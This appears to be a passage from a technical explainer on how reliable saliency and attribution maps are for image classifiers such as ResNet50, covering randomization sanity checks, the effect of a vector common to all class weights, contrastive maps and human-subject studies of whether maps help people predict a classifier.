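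The theorem also does not rule out the most direct method, which is to run the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this can work better than more complicated attribution methods once someone has stated exactly what they want to know. For the bird among leaves, it would mean replacing the leaves with grass, gravel or water as realistically as possible, and checking each time whether ResNet50 still predicts the bird.

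## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Unlike removal tests, which alter the photograph, randomization tests alter the network by replacing its learned weights with random numbers. If a heatmap of a bird looks the same afterward, it can't contain much information about the learned weights.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether maps depend on what the network has learned. One replaces the weights of a trained network, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels.

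### Replacing the weights from the top down

The first test has four steps:

1. Compute a map of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next block down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

For ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, not ResNet50, and randomized its layers from the top down in 17 stages. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and got similar results. They compared the maps with several measures, including the rank correlation between pixels and SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches.

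Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero during the backward pass, gave nearly the same picture throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by a Grad-CAM map.

Grad-CAM's pass depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did, possibly because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) also confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers, so the claim that these maps never change is too strong. But they also found that guided backpropagation ignores the later layers, which distinguish between classes.

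### Training on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it correctly predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradient maps changed a lot, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so someone who saw only those maps might well have trusted them. This test used small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), so it gives no direct evidence about ResNet50 or photographs.

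### Why integrated gradients gets two verdicts

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3 block by block, starting from the top layers. After several blocks, the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map, and the map's absolute values still had a high rank correlation with those of the original map. When the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

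Both results follow from the formula, which multiplies a pixel's distance from the baseline by its average gradient. Randomizing the weights changes only the gradient. Here is an example with three pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the baseline | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average gradient, randomized network | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
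| Map, trained network | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Map, randomized network | −4 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, because pixel 1 is much farther from the baseline than the others. The order is reversed when signs are included. Over thousands of pixels with random gradients, such reversals and agreements cancel out, so the correlation is near zero.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, pointed out in a 2018 reply that the method passes if one tests the signed map. This supports the calculation but not the usual way of displaying it, because a program that plots absolute values discards the sign, which is the part that depends most on the weights, and shows only where the photograph differs from the baseline.

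### Edges without a trained network

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no classifier, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. It most closely matched those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object, so people can easily mistake a map of edges for an explanation of the label.

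A network can produce edges without learning anything. Take a row of six pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, and a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. The score is the sum of the results after a ReLU. Only the two units next to the jump are active, and the gradient of the score is

$$(0, \; -1, \; -1, \; 1, \; 1, \; 0).$$

Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one convolution, a ReLU and a sum to explain why gradient maps can highlight edges. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. This pattern is the same throughout an even area such as a blue sky, but it changes at an edge. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks but don't prove it.

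### Why guided backpropagation resembles the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation produces such clear pictures. Take one patch $y$ of the photograph, and suppose its contribution to a logit is $\sum_i v_i \, \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y)$, where the filters $w_i$ and the weights $v_i$ are random. The two methods then give

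$$\text{gradient} = \sum_{i:\, w_i \cdot y > 0} v_i \, w_i, \qquad \text{guided} = \sum_{i:\, w_i \cdot y > 0} \text{ReLU}(v_i) \, w_i.$$

Both sums include only the filters that respond to the patch, and these tend to point in the same direction as the patch. In the gradient, half of these filters have negative weights and cancel the other half, leaving some noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so nothing cancels and the sum points towards the patch.

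For example, let the patch be (1, 0) and the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each present once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of −1. Only the first two filters respond. Their gradient contributions sum to zero, while guided backpropagation gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is twice the patch. When this happens in every patch, the result looks like the photograph, whatever the class.

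Nie and colleagues prove this for random networks with enough filters. Adding more random layers on top barely changes the result, because the signals that arrive at the first layer still behave like random numbers centred on zero. A good likeness takes fewer filters when each filter has fewer weights. They estimate that a few thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. By the same rule, ResNet50's first layer would need roughly 15,000 filters, because each has 147 weights, but it has only 64. The rule gives only an upper bound on the number needed, but it suggests that ResNet50 would give a rough likeness at best.

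The theorems don't cover trained weights, so the evidence for those is experimental. Nie and colleagues tested a trained VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat, picking a different logit at random. The guided backpropagation images hardly changed, while the gradient map changed greatly.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that theories like this one describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that these maps represent the input information that the network uses, not a score for each input. It also notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. If this explanation is right, a map that barely depends on the class can still be useful, for instance when the network has discarded the irrelevant parts of the image in its early layers.

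### When the class gets lost on the way back

Other methods share this problem with guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues tested a family of methods that replace the gradient with their own rule, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the logit among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the pixels. One common version counts only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

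A long product of such matrices loses almost all information about where it started. Take the matrix

$$Z = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and two classes whose signals start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common. After one layer the signals are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), with a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. After two layers the similarity is 0.976, and after three it is 0.997. Sixt and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, the product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. This means that every starting signal ends up pointing in the same direction and only its size can differ. Since programs rescale a map before displaying it, every class gets the same picture.

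Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the effect goes by sending pairs of random signals back through VGG-16, ResNet50 and a small network. Of the methods with a modified rule, only DeepLIFT did not show the effect, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. For one photograph, a version of LRP gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Ordinary gradients don't converge like this because their matrices contain negative numbers. Guided backpropagation has an extra ReLU, so its backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices, and it fails for the different reason given by Nie and colleagues.

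Sixt and colleagues found that a few 3 by 3 convolutions on ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid are enough to make signals converge across the image. The network's 1 by 1 convolutions don't mix positions, so on their own they could make signals converge only within each position. A popular fix uses a different rule for the final fully connected layers. It helps with VGG-16, where it lets the class change the brightness of whole regions, though not the details within them. It didn't solve the problem in ResNet50, where average pooling sends the same signal to all 49 cells.

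### What happens on ResNet50

Sixt and colleagues also ran the weight test on ResNet50 and report that, as on VGG-16, some methods' maps changed and others' hardly did. Binder and colleagues likewise found that guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods when they randomized the weights of ResNet50 and two other networks, starting from the top.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) randomized all the convolutions and the final layer of a ResNet50 but kept the trained constants of batch normalization. Over 565 photographs, the maps from two LRP rules kept a similarity of about 0.25 to their originals. Integrated gradients and LayerCAM scored close to this, the highest of all the methods. The output of the randomized network no longer depended on which regions of the photograph LIME and a version of SHAP covered up, so at that stage the test compares an explanation of a classifier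 with an explanation of something that does not respond to its input. A similarity of 0.25 is therefore not a clear sign of partial failure.

Grad-CAM at ResNet50's last layer needs no experiment for the first step of the test. Randomizing only the final layer leaves the feature maps unchanged and gives each of them a new weight. In the two-channel example with the dog, the weights were 2 and −1 and the map was 8 in the top left cell, −2 in two others and 0 in the last. With new weights of 1 and 0.5, the map is

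$$1 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left cell is still the brightest. This map is also exactly right, because it splits the randomized network's logit into each cell's share, as the old map did for the trained network. Two maps can therefore look similar even when each is completely faithful to its own network, which contradicts the test's assumption that a good map changes when the network changes.

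### Similar maps for good reasons

Binder and colleagues turn this into a general objection. Strong activations tend to remain influential whatever random weights come next. Suppose a unit adds up two equally large groups of inputs with random weights, and the inputs in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. If the sum for the large group is positive, the chance that the small group's sum exceeds it is

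$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.03.$$

They estimated such probabilities from the activations of a trained ResNet50 and two other networks and found them low. Therefore, however random the top layers are, a faithful map will still show a blank lake as dark if it hardly activates the lower layers, and will usually still show a face as bright.

Shortcuts preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the network's 1000 logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. The part of the map that passed through the shortcut stayed practically the same, while the weaker part that passed through the convolutions changed a lot. Since the network's output had largely survived, a map that changed completely would have been wrong. ResNet50 has the same kind of shortcuts, so randomizing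 one of its layers at a time is a weak test. This objection is weaker when layers are randomized from the top down, because that also destroys the final layer's class weights. The shortcuts can then still carry the outline of the object, but not the information that made the network choose one breed over another.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images also matter, because an MNIST picture contains only a digit and a correct map has to highlight it whether or not the network has learned anything. ImageNet photographs, with one object near the centre, could have a milder version of the same problem. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the maps for a trained and an untrained network should highlight different places. In one task, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label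 depended only on the object from the first of two groups of classes. They trained a ResNet18 on this task to an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for an untrained one.

So guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld go too far in concluding that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. Training on the pairs could change every layer, including the early ones that guided backpropagation depends on, so their result is compatible with the finding that its maps ignore the later layers. They didn't test whether the map changes with the class in a network that has to recognize both objects. They also show example images without measuring how often the method gets them right.

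### Noise passes too

There is a more basic problem with rewarding change. SSIM multiplies a term for the means of two patches by a term for their covariance $\sigma_{AB}$,

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is almost zero. A method that ignores the network and draws random dots would therefore do extremely well. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and squared differences have the same flaw.

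This weakens the good result for plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks. When Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches of photographs with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than gradients, although they had done worse under randomization. But other removal tests on ResNet50 have given conflicting results on whether guided backpropagation beats a plain gradient, so this result doesn't settle which of the two methods is more faithful.

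Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest measuring change only at pixels to which the remaining trained layers respond, and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through shortcuts. The second change would have to be worked out separately for each architecture, so they don't offer a finished procedure.

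Later work has adopted some of this advice. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of their criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several, even though one of its own methods ranked pixels almost identically after the last three layers of a VGG16 were randomized. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers in ResNet50 and other networks. It measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map that turns into its exact negative counts as unchanged.

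*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses full randomization for its original purpose, to test whether its maps, which look like edge drawings, show anything more than edges. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks was 0.278, and the highlighted regions overlapped by only 4.2% of their combined area. A pure edge detector would have given a correlation of 1 and an overlap of 100%, so the results are good evidence against one. Noise would also have produced low numbers, though, so the results aren't evidence that the highlighted pixels are the right ones.

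### What a pass or a failure means

Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights in some way, but a noisy map can pass too. Failing is more informative, but the failure has to be explained before the method can be blamed. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, attributes a failure to the combination of method, network and task, in which the architecture alone is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. For guided backpropagation, theory and experiments both point to the backward rule itself, and the method remains a poor choice for investigating why ResNet50 chose one class over another.

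Changing the class answers that question more directly than changing the weights. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for methods that lose class information during the backward pass, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. This test leaves the trained network intact, so it avoids the objection that a half-random network is unlike any network people use. It takes one extra backward pass, or none for ResNet50's class activation map, and anyone can run it on the photograph they want to understand.

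## Can the map change while the prediction stays the same?

Randomizing ResNet50's weights changes its maps but also ruins its predictions. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the final layer changes every class's map and leaves every probability exactly as it was, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. This limits what a map of a single logit can prove about the evidence for a prediction.

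### One vector added to every class

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit rises by the same amount $t$, the factor $e^t$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_c+t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+t}} = \frac{e^t e^{s_c}}{e^t \sum_j e^{s_j}} = p_c.$$

The amount can differ between photographs, as long as it is the same for all 1000 classes. In ResNet50, one can produce such a rise by adding the same 2048 numbers $v_k$ to the final weights of every class. If $\bar{A}^k$ is the mean of feature map $k$, the new logits and class activation maps are

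$$s'_c = s_c + \sum_k v_k \bar{A}^k, \qquad M'^c_{ij} = M^c_{ij} + \sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The extra term in the logit is the same for every class, so the probabilities don't change for any photograph. The maps do change, because their extra term varies from cell to cell.

In the two-channel example, the class "dog" had weights of 2 and −1 and a logit of 1. Suppose "cat" has weights of 0 and 0.5, which gives it a logit of 0.5. Now add 0 and 3 to the weights of both classes. The second channel has a mean of 1, so both logits rise by 3, to 4 and 3.5. The dog still leads by 0.5, and if these are the only classes, its probability is still 0.62. But its map changes from

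$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two cells that counted against the dog now count in its favour. Both maps are correct, because the mean of each map equals its dog logit, which was 1 before and is 4 now. A class activation map at ResNet50's last layer divides the logit exactly among its cells, but the predictions don't determine the logit.

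In the extreme case, one can subtract the dog class's own weights from those of every class. The dog map is then blank for every photograph, although the network recognizes dogs as well as before. For a single photograph, one can usually give a class any map by choosing what to subtract, because there are 2048 numbers to choose and only 49 cells in the map.

Removal tests that record a single logit have the same weakness. Setting the top right cell's activations to zero raises the dog logit by 0.5 with the original weights but lowers it by 1 with the new weights. The dog's lead over the cat rises by 0.75 in both cases.

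### Why this class and not that one?

The common vector cancels when one logit is subtracted from another, so a map of the difference is unaffected. Such a map is called contrastive because it explains why the network prefers one class to another. These are the maps in the example, with the cells in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right:

| What the map explains | Original weights | After adding (0, 3) |
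|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 8, −2, −2, 0 | 8, 4, 4, 0 |
| Cat logit | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 7, 7, 0 |
| Dog logit minus cat logit | 8, −3, −3, 0 | 8, −3, −3, 0 |
| Logarithm of the dog's probability | 3.0, −1.1, −1.1, 0 | 3.0, −1.1, −1.1, 0 |

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" According to *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022), the method backpropagates a loss that compares the predicted class P with the contrast class Q. If that loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and the network is nearly certain of P, the loss has approximately the same gradient as $s_P - s_Q$. The counterfactual version of Grad-CAM instead reverses the sign of the gradient, which doesn't remove the common vector.

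With 1000 classes, someone has to choose what to compare the class with. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or a smooth version of the maximum called log-sum-exp. The mean gives each of the 999 other classes equal weight, so a rival dog breed counts no more than a teapot. A furry ear that supports both breeds then stays bright. The maximum uses only the runner-up, so the ear disappears, but the map can change abruptly when another class takes second place. The log-sum-exp version gives the log-odds of the class:

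$$s_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{s_j} = \log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}.$$

This weights the other classes by their probabilities. If the class has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.09, the runner-up gets 90% of the weight in the comparison.

Maps of probabilities are also contrastive. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* shows that a Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of maps that each compare the class with one other class. The gradient of $p_c$ is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ times the gradient of the log-odds. So for a method that uses a single gradient, such as Grad-CAM, the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds give the same map after each map is divided by its maximum. The log-odds map has the practical advantage of not fading when the network is confident.

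### Which of the two should one map?

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities over logits. The gradient of the correct class's probability, unlike that of its logit, captures an input's whole effect on the training loss. Integrated gradients is also supposed to give identical maps for networks with identical outputs, but it loses this property when applied to logits. They suggest that methods such as Grad-CAM may still do better with logits, because their gradients can vanish when computed from probabilities.

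*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse in its tests. CAM methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities, and methods like integrated gradients did better with logits. The theory shows which maps a common vector can change, but it apparently doesn't predict which will score well.

Logit maps are worth keeping because a contrastive map hides evidence that two classes share. Suppose ResNet50 relies on leaves to recognize two species of forest bird. A map of one species against the other can be dark over the leaves, even though the leaves ruled out every seabird. A map of the same species against a gull would be more likely to highlight the leaves. A contrastive map therefore shows only the evidence for one class over another, and it depends on which rival is chosen.

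A positive value in a contrastive map can also arise either because a cell raises the target's logit or because it lowers the rival's. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) separates these effects for concepts, which are visual features extracted automatically from the network's activations, and labels each concept's effect as shared, one-sided or directly contrastive. This is useful when the classifier confuses similar classes, but the labels depend on the individual logits, which can change while the prediction stays the same. With the original weights, the top right cell lowers the dog logit and raises the cat logit, so its effect is directly contrastive. With the new weights it raises both, so its effect is shared, although its contrastive value is still −3.

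The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM also makes less sense here, because a negative cell in a contrastive map is evidence for the rival class. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) leaves out all the ReLUs in its contrastive Grad-CAM for vision transformers and takes the gradient from the softmax output.

### The same freedom at the pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make the same argument about saliency maps in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding a function $g(x)$ of the image to all the logits changes every logit's gradient by $\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function, the gradient can become anything, while the loss and its gradient stay the same. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

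This makes it puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks show objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class, and that a saliency map looks sensible when this measure resembles the real distribution of photographs. To test this, they used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, training some to increase this resemblance and one to reduce it. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy, which should hardly fall if those pixels are unimportant. Accuracy fell least with gradients from the networks trained to increase the resemblance and most with gradients from the network trained to reduce it.

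In a second experiment, they used the gradients of each of these networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The gradients from the networks with more resemblance did better than the ordinary network's own. This fits the idea that a saliency map partly shows what a class looks like, regardless of the network being explained. But those gradients were also less noisy, which may have improved the pixel ranking.

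Srinivas and Fleuret advise against logit gradients and recommend that removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. But a tiny, fast ripple in the loss can dominate its gradients too, as in the SmoothGrad example. Contrastive maps in pixel space don't avoid this problem, because subtracting logits removes only what the classes have in common.

### Does training leave the common part open?

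A large common vector is possible, but ordinary training probably doesn't produce one in ResNet50. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit is $p_c - t_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class and $t_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The $p_c$ and the $t_c$ each sum to 1 over all classes, so the gradients sum to zero. In plain gradient descent, the changes to the 1000 weights on a given channel therefore cancel, and the average weight stays the same. If the starting weights are random and centred on zero, that average is close to zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, brings it closer still.

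Adam, a popular training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The changes then no longer cancel, so the average can drift.

Anyone with the weights can check this by averaging the 1000 weight vectors. Subtracting the average from every class leaves the predictions unchanged and gives the same maps whatever common vector someone added before. In the example, the dog's weights become 1 and −0.75 both with and without the added (0, 3), and its map becomes

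$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With two classes, this is half the contrastive map, and with 1000 classes it is 99.9% of the map that *DiffGradCAM* computes by subtracting the mean of the other logits.

### Changing how the last layer is trained

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) measured how much the maps depend on how the last layer is trained. They froze the rest of the network and trained a new final layer with either cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-s_c})$. A logit of 0 means 50%, and adding 3 to it raises the probability to 95%. Unlike with cross-entropy, adding the same amount to every logit changes the loss, so training discourages logits that include evidence common to all classes.

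They scored the maps with GridPG, using grids of nine photographs instead of four, so a uniform map would get 11%. These are the results for a ResNet50 trained with labels:

| Method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 9% | 32% |
| Gradient times input | 10% | 18% |
| Integrated gradients | 14% | 28% |
| Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |

Accuracy was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 75.6% with binary cross-entropy, so the maps changed much more than the network's performance. Gairola and colleagues also constructed two final layers that give identical probabilities for every image, to show that a common vector alone can have such an effect. In their example, the LRP map for "bighorn" scored 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

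The training setup may partly explain the low scores with cross-entropy. Training used Adam and applied no weight decay to the new layers, so the common part could drift. The two trained layers don't always make the same predictions, so they also differ by more than a common vector. Comparing contrastive maps from the two layers would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the common part.

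The better scores also may not mean that the maps are more faithful. The grid test measures localization, and Gairola and colleagues built each network's grids from the photographs that network classified most confidently. When they removed the least important pixels from images given to unmodified ResNet50s, only LRP consistently did better with binary cross-entropy.

Grad-CAM's improvement didn't carry over reliably to ResNet50s that had learned their features without labels, but LRP's did. For three such networks, LRP's score rose from 52% to 92%, from 50% to 80% and from 48% to 66%. Gairola and colleagues conclude that training the last layer differently matters more for the maps than how the rest of the network learned its features. That seems right for LRP but too strong for Grad-CAM.

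This matters to anyone who downloads a trained ResNet50, because published weights come from different training recipes. For example, the 2021 recipe in *ResNet Strikes Back*, for the timm software library, used binary cross-entropy. If two sets of weights give different maps of the same photograph, they may rely on different evidence, as the shape and texture experiments suggest, or their logits may differ only in the part shared by all classes. Subtracting the average weight vector from each set rules out the second explanation. If the maps still differ, the networks weigh the image differently, at least in their last feature maps.

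### Small changes to the photograph or the network

Researchers have also changed maps deliberately. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG19 to add the same amount to all its logits, which left its probabilities unchanged. The amount depended on the top left corner of the network's last feature maps. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted that corner for a football, a maze and a dog, while maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

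The highlight appears only in the corner, which is a little surprising. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, so the change to the network should have brightened every cell with strong activations. The code may have multiplied gradients and activations cell by cell, as HiResCAM does. Either way, further training wouldn't repair the network, because the added term has no effect on the loss.

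Lerma and Lucas contrast their altered VGG19 with a network that recognizes horses by a watermark on the photographs. A highlight on the watermark correctly shows a problem with that network, while the highlight in the altered VGG19 shows nothing about how the network makes its predictions. Someone who saw only the map couldn't tell the two cases apart, so a misleading map can wrongly suggest a problem as well as hide one.

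Other researchers have changed maps without using the common vector. Lerma and Lucas report that Ghorbani and colleagues found small changes to images that altered the maps but not the predictions, and that Heo and colleagues fine-tuned networks to produce misleading maps without reducing the networks' accuracy. The image changes didn't specifically target CAM methods, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, but the fine-tuning did target Grad-CAM.

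Some maps also depend on where the preprocessing puts zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed this with two handwritten-digit networks that gave identical outputs, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical maps, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero didn't. Integrated gradients did give identical maps when the baseline was black for both networks.

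Contrastive maps can also change with the image or the lower layers while the prediction stays the same. Average pooling ignores position, so swapping the contents of two cells moves the highlights without changing any logit. The new map is correct because the evidence is now in a different cell, but one couldn't have worked that out from the prediction.

Some training methods reduce the instability. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) reports that some training losses designed to keep a network's label the same under small changes to the image also help keep its maps similar. Using these losses means training a different network, so they can't stabilize the maps of an existing ResNet50.

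### Using a map as proof

Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making", and argues that current methods aren't generally reliable enough for this. A common vector can change the map without changing the prediction, which is a concrete reason to agree with her when the person presenting the map has an interest in what it shows.

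Suppose a company shows an auditor a heatmap to prove that its ResNet50 recognizes birds by their plumage and not by the leaves around them. The auditor can't learn anything about the map by checking the network's predictions, because another network with the same predictions could have a different map. Recomputing the map from the company's weights can confirm that nobody edited the heatmap, but any vector common to all the class weights will still affect the result. The auditor can remove that vector's effect by subtracting the average weight vector or by asking for a contrastive map.

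The company can still choose a favourable photograph or rival class. If it compares one forest bird with another, the leaves may stay dark on the map even though the network depends on them. The auditor should therefore choose the photographs and rivals, but this doesn't protect against a network fine-tuned to give misleading maps. A more direct check is to replace the leaves in several photographs and see whether the probabilities change. Adding the same vector to every class's weights can't affect the result, and changing the map alone can't conceal the network's dependence on the leaves.

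## Do attention maps help people find what a classifier relies on?

An auditor with an accurate map still has to draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested this by showing people maps and asking them questions about a classifier. The maps helped most when people could easily guess what the network was responding to, and much less when the classes looked alike or the problem was unexpected.

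### Early evidence for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs with two kinds of object, made a picture to explain one of the two classes, and asked 43 online workers which class it was. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 50%, so the improvement is real but the result is still poor. The test also doesn't measure what an auditor needs to know, because a picture that simply outlined the named object would get the best score, whatever the network had used.

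In another study, 54 workers compared pictures from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for photographs that both had labelled correctly. They rated the networks' reliability on a scale where 1 meant VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and 2 meant it was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so people picked the better network from the pictures alone. However, most of this preference appeared with guided backpropagation alone, which does little to explain why a network chose a class. AlexNet's first layer has larger filters and a larger stride than VGG-16's, so its pictures may just have looked coarser.

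The best-known success involves gender bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on further search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set with a balanced mix of men and women. Grad-CAM maps were bright over faces and hair, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses without changing the size of either class, and the retrained network reached 90%.

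Selvaraju and colleagues used a map to diagnose the problem here, and the diagnosis led them to a better network. But a bright face on the map doesn't show that the network responds to gender, since age or expression would light up the same cells. The researchers inferred the role of gender themselves. They had also balanced the test set by gender, which suggests that they already had it in mind. Counting the errors for men and women separately would have revealed the same problem without a map. They call the case a proof of concept, which seems right.

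### Learning to predict the network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured understanding more directly, by testing whether people could predict a classifier's output for new images, including its mistakes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Some participants saw a map with each of the five images, and others saw only the image and the prediction. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the network.

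Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for three tasks. In one, an InceptionV1 network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. In another, a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves. The third task used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows accuracy relative to people who saw no maps, so 1.10 means 10% better:

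| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised accuracy in the last round from 62.9% to 84.1%. This is good evidence that a map can reveal reliance on the background, because half of the predictions people saw were wrong, so they couldn't succeed just by recognizing the animals. For the foxes, no method made a significant difference. The study had about 30 people per group, so it could have missed an improvement of a few points, but not one as large as Grad-CAM's with the huskies.

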